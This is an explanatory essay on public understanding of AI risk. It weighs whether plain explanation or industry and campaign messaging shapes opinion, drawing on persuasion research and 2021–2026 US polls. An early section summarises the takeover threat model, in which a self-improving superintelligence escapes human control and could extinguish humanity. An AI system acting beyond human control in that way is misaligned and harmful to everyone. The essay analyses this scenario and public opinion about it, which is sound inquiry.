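# Do ordinary people understand AI risk when it is explained plainly, and how far does industry messaging shape what they think?

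## The claims and how they can be tested

Some people who warn about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) hold that ordinary people understand the risk, and respond sensibly, when somebody explains it honestly and simply. This is the plain-explanation claim. Others hold the messaging claim, which is that public views on AI risk mostly follow the messages of organised interests, above all AI companies. In a poll on AI regulation, a majority for or against a law can reflect citizens' own judgement if the plain-explanation claim is right, but mainly reflects which interests paid to reach the most people if the messaging claim is right.

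### The danger in dispute

Several of the largest AI companies say they want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term has no agreed definition. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* quotes several, including one from the charter of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, said in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight", according to *‘It’s missing something’* (2025).

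Extinction risk, in this debate, is the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all or nearly all humans. *The Compendium*, a long argument by Leahy, Alfour and colleagues for readers without technical knowledge, explains the fear in a few steps. Companies automate one human task after another until an AI can do everything a person can do at a computer. That includes AI research, so the AI can then work on better AI, and its abilities soon far exceed ours. Nobody yet knows how to give such a system goals that reliably match what people want, and nobody could overrule it afterwards. Humans have driven many species extinct without malice, and a superintelligence might reshape the world with the same indifference to us.

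In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined hundreds of others in signing a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (reprinted in Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause*). Other experts think the worry is remote or ill-founded. The German computer scientist Kristian Kersting told Fortune (2025) that machines will need a long time to match human intelligence, if they ever do, and that he worries far more about discrimination by existing systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of extinction, because there are no past data to calibrate an estimate. Given this disagreement, a citizen who understands the argument and rejects it may still be "responding sensibly".

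### The plain-explanation claim

In his 2025 essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) advises people who fear extinction from AI to say so, loudly and often. The essay is partly an appeal for pre-orders of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he was about to publish with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argues that listeners pick up social cues, so a speaker who seems ashamed of the belief teaches them to find it shameful, while one who treats the threat as obvious and serious gets a more serious hearing. He also thinks that people who raise a milder worry instead of their real one sound "fishy", and that audiences notice.

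Soares's evidence is his own experience. At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years. Soares also cites endorsements for the book. Of about seven national security professionals whom he and his co-author approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. He acknowledges that this evidence is filtered, since few celebrities answered his cold e-mails, and most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment.

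This is decent evidence that eminent people will hear the argument out, but very weak evidence about everyone else. The essay includes no test on ordinary voters, although it ends with the hope that "your neighbor" will soon take the danger seriously.

Soares also discusses SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the drafters to name the extinction threat outright. After the governor vetoed the bill, one of the drafters, a friend of his, concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that it had been too timid, because requiring annual paperwork does not look like a response to a mortal danger. He concedes that the episode fits both readings, and much of the evidence on public opinion is also open to conflicting interpretations.

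Readers who replied to the essay online criticized its advice. One agreed that confidence helps, but thought it a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't find it obvious, because they will wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots. The same critic thought that the dinner showed which beliefs people receive well but nothing about how to voice them, and that a stricter SB 1047 would have been less likely to pass. Soares answered that he didn't want anyone to feign certainty, and that he had recommended a bill with a different aim, more for its effect on the conversation than for its chance of passing. Another reply seems to me the most difficult for the claim. Its writer put the risk nearer 25% than 90% and could not honestly tell people that AI development "should stop", because some ways of stopping might make things much worse. Two speakers can therefore both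 be plain and sincere and still give an audience different ideas of what to do.

Others doubt that laypeople take in the argument at all. A commenter on *The Compendium* reported that family and friends almost always start from disbelief. They picture an AGI as rather human and cooperative, and ask why it would do anything so extreme. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to talk to the public, argues that resistance is to be expected for general reasons: people avoid reminders of death, misjudge exponential growth, and struggle with information that has no personal reference point. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, writes instead that most laypeople and policymakers have never heard of superintelligence or extinction risk, and that experts who worry about respectability mistake a lack of information for a failure of persuasion. He designed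 a programme of briefings for lawmakers on this premise, so he has a stake in it, but a survey can check it.

### The messaging claim, from both sides

Critics of the AI industry say that companies shape public opinion, and many compare their methods with the tobacco industry's. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a "Deny and Delay Playbook" in which industries sponsored favourable science, stressed the uncertainty and insisted that nobody act until more evidence arrived. It says industries did this over cigarettes, acid rain, the ozone layer and the climate, and it sees the same pattern in AI. The paper prints tobacco-era testimony from 1965, a climate paper from 1990 and a letter on AI regulation from 2024 side by side, and invites the reader to guess which is which. The similarity is striking but proves little, since people with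 good reasons to wait would use similar words. Another of the paper's findings is harder to dismiss. Five of the seventeen people who wrote a call for "science- and evidence-based AI policy" had for-profit ties that the article did not disclose. However, this finding concerns what reaches policymakers, and an effect on public opinion still has to be shown. The historian Naomi Oreskes, who studied the tobacco and fossil-fuel campaigns, also compares them with the conduct of technology companies in Center for Humane Technology's *Weaponizing Uncertainty*.

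A different charge is that AI companies frighten people on purpose. Their executives talk about catastrophe, whereas tobacco firms asked for more research. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* treats this talk of catastrophe as a new form of corporate distraction. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) likewise argues that companies gain from public panic because it draws attention away from present harms and gives them more influence over regulation.

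It is hard for one strategy to both calm and frighten the public, and industry leaders don't all say the same thing about AI risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving soon, and Mark Zuckerberg in 2016 called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* collects such remarks. David Krueger, one of the writers who draw the tobacco parallel, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the idea of extinction as a corporate publicity stunt is "demonstrably false", since the concern is decades old and predates both OpenAI and Anthropic. In the same testimony, available on openparliament.ca, he conceded that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. The age of the idea shows that these companies did not invent it, but it doesn't show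 whether they use it.

It is hard to infer people's motives from what they say about AI risk. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team there, publicly supported him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that observers widely saw Hubinger's post as either a disastrous blunder or calculated fear marketing.

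Industry groups say that well-funded campaigners have alarmed the public. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made a milder complaint in 2024, asking for AI policy based on evidence rather than "existential angst". Wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the AI safety movement over a decade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But that money went to nonprofits and grants aimed at elite institutions, and the movement turned to popular video only recently, so it is hard to credit the whole sum with changing public opinion. Industry money also reaches video creators. Obsolete describes offers of $5,000 per TikTok clip for warnings about China.

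### Events, and how the claims can overlap

A third position is that people are influenced more by what happens to them than by what they are told. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes how, after the alarm of a few years earlier, people began to use AI for work, school and children's birthday parties, and stopped talking about the end of the world. One of Soares's critics similarly argued that officials in Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares disagreed, pointing out that congressional staff had already received him well in the summer of 2023. Events and messages are also not always separable. Coxon's resignation, for example, was an event that became a message when his post drew over 110 million views.

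Each position leads one to expect something different.

| Position | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain explanation works | People who hear an honest account understand it and can give reasons for their view | They cannot repeat the argument, or a bad argument moves them just as far |
| Companies calm or distract | Exposure to company messages lowers concern, or shifts it from present harms to distant ones | Heavy spending leaves opinion where it was |
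| Campaigners alarm | Concern follows campaign exposure | People whom no campaign reached worry as much |
| Events and experience dominate | Opinion shifts after incidents, or as people use AI themselves | Opinion shifts with messages while little else changes |

More than one of these claims can be true. A good explanation may work on nearly everyone who hears it, while funding determines how many people hear it. The Philadelphia Inquirer found that all the videos on one campaign organisation's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. Messages may also change the issue's salience, or how important people find it compared with other issues, without changing their opinions. For example, a voter can favour strict rules for AI for years without that view ever affecting how they vote.

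### What counts as a reasonable response

Since the experts disagree, agreement with Soares cannot be the measure of good sense, and neither can agreement with his critics. The measure has to be how people arrive at a view and hold it. Five tests will serve:

1. People can restate the argument in their own words, including the step from a capable machine to an uncontrollable one.
2. Strong arguments move them more than weak ones. If a muddled case for AI risk persuades as well as a careful one, the subject or the tone is doing the work.
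3. Their answers agree across equivalent wordings. The difficulty lies in "equivalent": a question that stresses safety and one that stresses competition with China differ in framing, and a person may reasonably weigh the added consideration.
4. Changes last for weeks or months, and do not vanish by the next day.
5. People weigh counterarguments and the interests of the speaker, whether that is a company with a product to sell or a campaigner with a book.

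No one passes all of these tests on every subject, and many settled opinions on taxes or trade would fail some of them, so the fair comparison is with how people handle other public questions. The fifth test also needs care, because people often rely on a cue, a signal from a person or group they trust or distrust, in place of the argument itself. It is sensible to discount claims from an interested party, but ignoring an argument as soon as they see who made it is a shortcut, though sometimes a good one.

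### Reading a survey or an experiment

Suppose a researcher surveys 1,000 adults drawn at random from the whole population (a probability sample), and 40% call AI a serious danger to humanity. The margin of error due to chance in who was selected is 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 1,000), or roughly 3 percentage points either way. About 95 out of 100 such samples would give a result within that distance of the true figure for the population.

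The researcher now splits the sample at random. One half reads an explanation of AI risk, and the other half, the control group, reads about something else. Suppose both halves start at 40%, and a week later the figure is 52% among those who read the explanation and 45% in the control group. In a before-and-after study, which asks the same questions before and after a message but has no control group, the explanation would appear to have raised the figure by 12 points. But the control group rose by 5 points without it, perhaps because of a story in the news, so the best estimate of the effect is 7 points. With 500 people in each group, that estimate has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the true effect could be anything from about 1 to 13 points.

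Many studies use opt-in panels of volunteers, which cost less than random samples. The margin-of-error formula accounts only for chance in who is sampled, not for how volunteers differ from everyone else. Randomly splitting a panel into groups still allows a fair comparison between them, though the effect in the whole population may be larger or smaller.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed attendees before and after a Harvard event about Soares's book and matched the answers of 89 of them. Any change in those answers describes only that audience, whose members had chosen to come. One of the two investigators had also co-written the book. Without a control group, nobody can tell how much the argument itself moved people and how much the occasion did.

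## What earlier research on persuasion and risk perception predicts

Experiments on messages about AI are recent, but psychologists and political scientists have studied public reactions to nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) food and election campaigns for decades. Their theories differ on how a plain explanation of AI risk, or an advertisement from an AI company, would affect what people think.

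### The deficit model

Surveys in the 1980s found that Europeans and Americans knew little textbook science, and some observers concluded that this ignorance had made the public suspicious of science. This view, known as the deficit model, holds that people resist a technology because they lack facts and will move closer to expert opinion once they have them.

Both sides of the AI dispute assume in some form that people's attitudes to AI risk depend on how much they know. Industry groups who say that campaigners have frightened the public imply that people would calm down if they knew more. Alfour's claim that most people have never heard of extinction risk implies instead that people are calm because they lack the facts.

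In *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008) tested the link between knowledge and attitudes using 193 nationally representative surveys from 40 countries. Each survey included a quiz, with true-or-false items such as "lasers work by focusing sound waves", and questions about attitudes to science in general or a particular technology. The researchers calculated how well quiz scores predicted favourable attitudes after adjusting for age, gender and education, then pooled 499 such estimates to get a coefficient of 0.08. Someone who scores one standard deviation above average on the quiz, higher than about five people in six, is only 0.08 standard deviations more favourable to science than the average person. Since 0.08 squared is 0.0064, knowledge accounts for less than 1% of the variation in attitudes beyond what the other factors explain.

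The link between knowledge and attitudes varied by subject. General knowledge predicted attitudes to science in general with a coefficient of 0.14, but it had almost no relation to attitudes to GM food and a slightly negative one to attitudes to environmental science. Knowledge of biology predicted attitudes to GM food slightly better, with published coefficients that add up to about 0.07, against 0.03 for general knowledge. This suggests that knowledge of the technology in question matters, although biology knowledge also predicted favourable views of environmental science, which the researchers found strange.

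Allum and colleagues made no causal claim, and people who already like science may learn more about it. Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, found the association between knowing about science and liking it in all but one of 144 countries. In the 2008 analysis, the association was unusually strong in the United States, so American findings about knowledge may not hold elsewhere.

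Some of the older studies that Allum and colleagues reviewed suggest that knowledge makes opinions firmer without pushing them in one direction. One, on agricultural biotechnology, linked high knowledge to both very positive and very negative attitudes. If AI is similar, a good explanation would make people's views more consistent, and some people would consistently be unworried about AI risk.

The deficit model also works only if experts agree. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) found that academic AI experts saw less risk in AI than the public did, and gave risk less weight relative to benefit. On that evidence, the model predicts that a better-informed public would worry less. But experts are divided over extinction, so the model can't predict which way better information would move public opinion on that question. A quiz about lasers also can't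 show whether people can follow an argument about machines that escape human control. The surveys are therefore weak evidence about whether people understand AI risk when it is explained plainly, though they are good evidence against the idea that general ignorance explains most public fear of technology.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues began asking people to rate hazards on several scales, an approach called the psychometric paradigm. They found that two qualities summed up most of the ratings. One was dread, or how catastrophic, fatal and hard to control a hazard seems. The other was unfamiliarity, or how new or poorly understood it seems. Nuclear power scored high on both, and laypeople rated it as very risky even though it had killed few people.

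Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with participants rating 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, on nine qualities. These included whether exposure is voluntary, whether the risk is new, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. Together the ratings explained 81.8% of the variation in how risky people on average thought each item was. But the two classic qualities, dread and unfamiliarity, overlapped. A single dimension, made up largely of dread and deadliness, correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk, and newness was partly associated with that dimension too. Dread has therefore held up better than unfamiliarity as a separate cause of concern.

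*Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, a critique of the whole approach, argues that novelty matters little, that researchers have measured dread badly, and that the model leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained. The last claim may still be compatible with the 81.8% figure, because Hussain and colleagues predicted the average rating of each hazard, and averaging removes the disagreements between individuals. The scales can explain why people in general fear nuclear war more than bicycles without explaining why one neighbour fears AI and another doesn't. The method is also somewhat circular, because asking people whether they dread something is close to asking whether they think it is dangerous.

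Where AI falls on these scales depends on which AI people have in mind. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) describes AI as typically high in novelty and low in perceived control, but it takes this from theory and did not measure it. Somebody who asks a chatbot for recipes has chosen to use it and can stop. The risk from the superintelligence described in *The Compendium* would be new, involuntary, uncontrollable and fatal to nearly everyone, which puts it near the top of almost every scale. Slovic's work therefore predicts that a plain explanation will raise concern, because people will think of that superintelligence instead of a chatbot. A frightening film could also raise concern, so a rise would not by itself show that anybody had understood the argument.

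If concern about AI came largely from unfamiliarity, it should fade as people get used to the technology. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* compared American views in 2024 and 2025 and found that they had not improved, even though more people were using AI. One year is a short test, but the result is consistent with unfamiliarity having little effect on concern.

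This research also suggests how a company could reassure people without mentioning risk. People who see a technology as useful tend to see it as safer too. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), perceived benefit had a weight of +0.71 in people's overall valuation of AI, and perceived risk had −0.50. An advertisement about new medicines might therefore make AI seem safer as well as more valuable. But it would only make AI seem safer if believing in the benefits lowers perceived risk. People who like AI for some other reason may rate it as both useful and safe, and then the advertisement would have less effect than the correlation suggests.

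### Non-attitudes

The theories so far assume that people have an opinion to change. The political scientist Philip Converse doubted that they do. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) used a survey in which the same Americans answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side twice, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had guessed.

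Suppose that a share *s* of the public holds a fixed opinion and everyone else chooses between two answers by coin toss each time they are asked. The share who give the same answer twice is then *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. If that share is 13/20, *s* = 0.30, so seven people in ten would have no real opinion.

Answers four years apart differed no more than answers two years apart. If people had been changing their minds for good reasons, the longer gap should have produced more change, since more would have happened in between. On one question, about leaving electric power and housing to private business, the answers fitted the coin-tossing pattern closely. Converse concluded that many respondents had "non-attitudes", meaning answers they made up to satisfy the interviewer. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions would produce the same instability among people with steady views. Both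 explanations are probably partly right, and they are hard to separate using survey answers alone.

Most people have had little occasion to form a view on superintelligence, so many of their survey answers should be non-attitudes, meaning answers made up on the spot. An explanation or an advertisement might change many of these answers on the day but have little effect a month later.

Zaller and Feldman (1992) argued that people carry around many ideas about an issue, some of which conflict, and answer a survey from whichever come to mind. Recent events and the questionnaire itself affect which ideas those are. Someone who worries about both losing control of AI and China getting ahead can sincerely give different answers on different days, because they have plenty of thoughts about AI but haven't settled how to weigh them.

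### Zaller's model of reception and acceptance

Zaller, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, published in 1992, built a theory of political persuasion on this idea. A message can change somebody's opinion only if they receive it, which means coming across it and taking it in, and then accept it. The chance of a change is therefore

P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept once received).

If 40% of the public receives a message and 20% of those people accept it, the message changes the opinions of 8% of the public (0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08).

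People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they are also quicker to notice when a message conflicts with their values. In the wording that Masaryk University's *Zaller's RAS Model* reprints, people resist such a message only if they have the "contextual information" to see the conflict. With invented figures, a message that goes against the audience's values might do this:

| Attention to politics | Chance of receiving | Chance of accepting | Chance of changing |
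|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Moderate | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| High | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 |

Moderately informed people change their views most. People who pay little attention would be easy to persuade but seldom hear the message, while close followers of politics hear it and reject it. But if the message suits everyone's values, acceptance doesn't fall as attention rises, and the best informed change their views most. *The RAS Model*, a test of the theory, also notes that a very intense and familiar message should reach even the least aware. If the chance that someone in the low-attention group receives the message rises from 10% to 80%, the chance that they change their view rises from 5% to 40%, the highest of the three groups.

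Spending increases reception of a message much more readily than acceptance of it. The plain-explanation claim is a prediction about acceptance, while the messaging claim is mostly about reception.

Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, extended the model to two opposing streams of messages. Suppose an explanation of AI risk reaches 40% of the public and 20% of those people accept it, while a company's advertisements reach 80% and 10% of those people accept them. Each side persuades 8% of the public, so a poll may show no change. An unchanged poll after heavy spending is poor evidence that the spending failed, because opinion might have moved toward the other side without it.

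Resistance also depends on knowing which side a message comes from, and the American parties have given people fewer cues about AI than about climate change. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* found that views of AI science were less politicised than views of climate science. The model implies that messages from either side will meet little resistance for now, and that opinions will become harder to change if the parties divide over AI.

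Zaller's evidence is limited because he inferred who had received a message from how much they knew about politics, without any record of what they had seen. Zaller (2012) later thought that the core of the model was sound but that the book had understated opinions which elites cannot easily control. Enns (2007), in *The Uniform Nature of Mass Opinion*, developed a rival theory in which opinion changes uniformly across groups, and tested it on attitudes to the Vietnam War and defence spending. If opinion changes that way, the moderately informed have no special importance.

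### Strong arguments against weak ones

Argument quality hardly matters in Zaller's equation, except as one possible reason for accepting an argument. Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied it directly in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). Their experiments concerned two local disputes, over limits on urban growth and over whether an extremist group could hold a rally. They first asked other people which arguments seemed persuasive, then gave participants strong or weak arguments for one side or both, repeating some of them.

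The strength of an argument mattered more than how often participants encountered it. Strong arguments on opposite sides tended to cancel out, and a weak argument set against a strong one could push people away from the side it was meant to help. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), the same researchers separated opposing messages by days or weeks. Most people then gave more weight to whichever message came last, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. Those who had thought carefully about the first message were more likely to stick with it.

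These results count against a crude version of the messaging claim, that whoever repeats a message most often wins. They only partly support the plain-explanation claim, because Chong and Druckman measured strength by asking people what they found persuasive, and a misleading argument can score well on that measure. The appeal to competition with China might be strong in this sense even if its reasoning is unsound. The timing finding also implies an advantage for whoever can afford to advertise in the last week before a vote.

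### Small movements in the same direction

Alexander Coppock's *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) reports a series of randomised experiments on political issues in which most groups moved a little in the direction of the information they received. Groups that began far apart moved by similar amounts. If 70% of one party and 30% of the other support a law, for example, a good article might raise support to 74% and 34%, leaving the gap unchanged. Many political scientists once expected persuasion to backfire and make opponents more convinced of their original view, but this almost never happened in the experiments.

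This is hard to reconcile with Zaller's theory, which predicts that politically aware opponents will resist more than others. But the two theories conflict less than they seem to, because experimenters show the message to nearly all their participants, whereas most people outside the laboratory never see it. If an article moves its readers by 4 points and reaches a tenth of the public, public opinion moves by 0.4 points, which is too little for an ordinary survey to detect.

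Coppock's work predicts that an honest explanation of AI risk will make both enthusiasts and sceptics somewhat more concerned, and that an industry message containing information will make both less concerned. People who respond to evidence will also respond to a one-sided selection of it, and the experiments do not show that they can tell when a selection is one-sided.

### Predictions for AI

None of this research was about AI advertising, so the entries in the table are inferences. The theories' predictions differ most when people encounter both messages, which is the situation closest to a real campaign.

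| Theory | A plain explanation | A company advertisement | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit model | Opinion moves towards the experts, who disagree about extinction | Little effect unless it adds facts | The message with more accurate facts prevails |
| Slovic: dread and unfamiliarity | Concern rises as people picture a catastrophe they cannot control | Concern falls if the benefits seem large | Depends on which picture of AI stays in mind |
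| Converse: non-attitudes | Many answers shift on the day, but few last | The same | Unstable answers with no clear direction |
| Zaller: reception and acceptance | Persuades some of those it reaches, but reaches few without publicity | Reaches many, though people who distrust the company reject it | The more widely heard side gains, if people accept both messages equally readily |
| Chong and Druckman: competing frames | Works if the audience finds the argument strong, however rarely they hear it | Works on the same condition, and repetition adds little | Two strong arguments cancel out, but the later one wins if weeks separate them |
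| Coppock: parallel persuasion | Most groups become slightly more concerned | Most groups become slightly less concerned, if it contains information | A small net change, in a similar direction for most groups |

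## What national surveys find

Surveys can't test most of these predictions, because pollsters don't control which messages people see. They can only record what people think while companies, campaigners and events all compete for their attention. The level of concern about AI on a given date, its trend over the years, and the importance people give AI relative to other issues are separate measures. For example, people can be very worried about AI but no more worried than they were three years ago.

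### How worried Americans are

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel on 24–28 September 2026. According to results published by Boston 25 News, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow". Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 members of a randomly recruited panel in February and found that 63% said "too quickly", 19% about right and 2% too slow, while 16% chose "not sure". Almost nobody in the AP-NORC poll was undecided. The polls were seven months apart, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people without a firm view mostly choose "about right" when they have to answer, and that the majority for "too fast" does not depend on them.

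Views of AI's overall effect are also more negative than positive. Three other pollsters asked about this effect in 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on two rounds of interviews with a probability-based panel, 1,330 people in February and March and 1,320 in June and July. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on telephone interviews with 1,397 adults, using randomly dialled numbers, on 19–23 March. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers harm and good to society in general.

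| Pollster | Subject of the question | Negative | Positive | Equally both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Society, next 20 years | 40% | 16% | 31% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, first round | United States, next 10 years | 42% | 17% | 32% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, second round | The same | 39% | 18% | 35% |
| Gallup | Harm or good to society | 39% | 9% | 52% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Harm or good in daily life | 55% | 34% | Not offered |

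Quinnipiac's poll was the only one to find a pessimistic majority, and it was also the only one without a middle answer. Among people who took a side, 81% chose harm in Gallup's poll (39 out of 48 percentage points), compared with 62% in Quinnipiac's (55 out of 89). One question was about society and the other about daily life, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the figures suggest that many people in the middle lean towards the benefits when they have to choose. Answers are more positive still when people are asked whether they like AI. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers* found that 49% of Americans had a favourable view of it.

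People expect AI to harm others more than themselves. Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed 2,519 members of a commercial web panel in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). About 49% thought AI very risky for society, but only 24% thought it very risky for themselves. In Quinnipiac's survey, 70% of respondents expected AI to reduce job opportunities, while 30% of those with jobs were concerned about their own. People rely more on what they have heard when judging society than when judging their own lives, which they see directly. Messaging could therefore explain part of the gap, but the gap doesn't show whose messaging is responsible.

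People also fear AI more in some fields than in others. In the Annenberg rounds, 57% expected AI to help medical research and 16% expected it to do harm. For privacy and data security the figures were 6% and 69%, and for children's safety online they were 11% and 61%. These distinctions are reasonable, and people who were simply scared of the word "AI" would be unlikely to make them. Most people would also already believe the message of the company advertisement about new medicines from the previous section.

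About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. This is weak evidence that they accept the argument about superintelligence, because hardly anybody would call human control unimportant, and roughly as many people gave the same answer about protecting workers. One respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota, told reporters that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. When he discussed the larger danger, he mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill everybody, and said that people could relate to it. His answer to the poll may have been based on his memory of the film rather than on an argument about AI risk.

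Majorities also want more regulation. In the second Annenberg round, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said too much. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that in the first round, even among the few who expected AI's effect to be very positive, 43% thought the government had done too little. Fox News found in December 2025 that 8 in 10 voters preferred developing AI carefully to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. The next section discusses why the wording of that question matters.

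People agree far less on who should regulate AI. Voters in the Fox News poll were split among the technology industry itself (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%). When Annenberg offered only federal or state government, 52% chose federal, 15% chose state and 33% weren't sure. In Pew's survey, 67% of respondents had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively. So most people have an opinion on whether there should be rules, but many haven't formed one on what the rules should be or who should make them.

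### Has concern grown?

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, or the reverse. The latest round, *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), surveyed 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 points.

| | Nov 2021 | Dec 2022 | Aug 2023 | Aug 2024 | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
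| More concerned | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Equally both | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

All of the growth in Americans' concern about AI since 2021 came between December 2022 and August 2023, though Pew Research Center (2026) headed its chart of these figures "Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time". Concern then stayed level for three years, even as the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (the question differed slightly each time). If familiarity calmed people, or if each new warning added to their alarm, one would expect concern to have changed. Both may have happened and cancelled out.

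Gallup found that the share of people who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Opinion has therefore soured quickly since 2025 but has hardly changed since 2023, so the trend depends heavily on the starting year.

The Quinnipiac poll shows the steepest recent rise in pessimism. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share who saw more good fell from 38% to 34%, and the share without an opinion fell from 18% to 11%, so the net shift toward pessimism came more from the undecided than from optimists. Sampling error can't easily explain an 11-point rise, since the margin of error on the difference between two polls of this size is about 5 points. People did not feel better informed, however. In Quinnipiac's trend figures, the share who felt they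 knew a great deal or a good amount about AI was 47% in 2025 and 45% in 2026.

These polls differ on how general concern changed over roughly the same year, but the share expecting fewer jobs rose in all of them. It went from 56% to 70% in the Quinnipiac poll, from 73% to 79% in Gallup's, and from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026 in Pew's. Of the claims that Americans have become more worried, the one about employment has the best support.

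It is less clear whether alarm surged in the late summer of 2026. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18–21 September, says it did. But the share answering "too fast" in AP-NORC's poll a week later was within a percentage point of Pew's February figure, even though the heads of some AI companies had by then called for a slowdown.

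The two Annenberg rounds are especially useful because 1,241 people took part in both. Over four months, the share of these people who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country fell by 1.4 points (95% confidence interval −5.1 to +2.3), so there may have been no change. But their opposition to new data centres in their own area rose by 12.5 points. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) found a larger rise among voters, from 42% in December 2025 to 63% in July 2026.

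In the Emerson figures, opposition also grew more among people with more education, rising by 27 points among those with postgraduate degrees, 25 among those with college degrees and 9 among those with a high school degree. Zaller's model predicts this pattern when a message suits people's values, because educated people tend to follow the news and so hear the message more often. Opposition of this kind is weak evidence of what people think about superintelligence, though. When Quinnipiac's interviewers offered opponents three possible reasons, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise.

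The repeated interviews also allow a test of Converse's idea that people make up many survey answers on the spot. In the coin-tossing model, if fixed opinions divide evenly between the two sides, the correlation between answers in two interviews equals the share of people who hold a fixed opinion, which was 0.30 in the example from his data. Annenberg reports a correlation of 0.64 for AI's effect on the country, so opinions about AI in general look a good deal firmer than expected under the non-attitudes theory. The figure somewhat overstates how settled the public's opinions are, because it covers only 1,089 of the 1,241 people, evidently those who gave a definite answer both times. Nobody has published a similar check on answers about extinction, on which fewer people probably have a settled view.

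### AI beside other issues

The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. The 25% in the title are the voters who said extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

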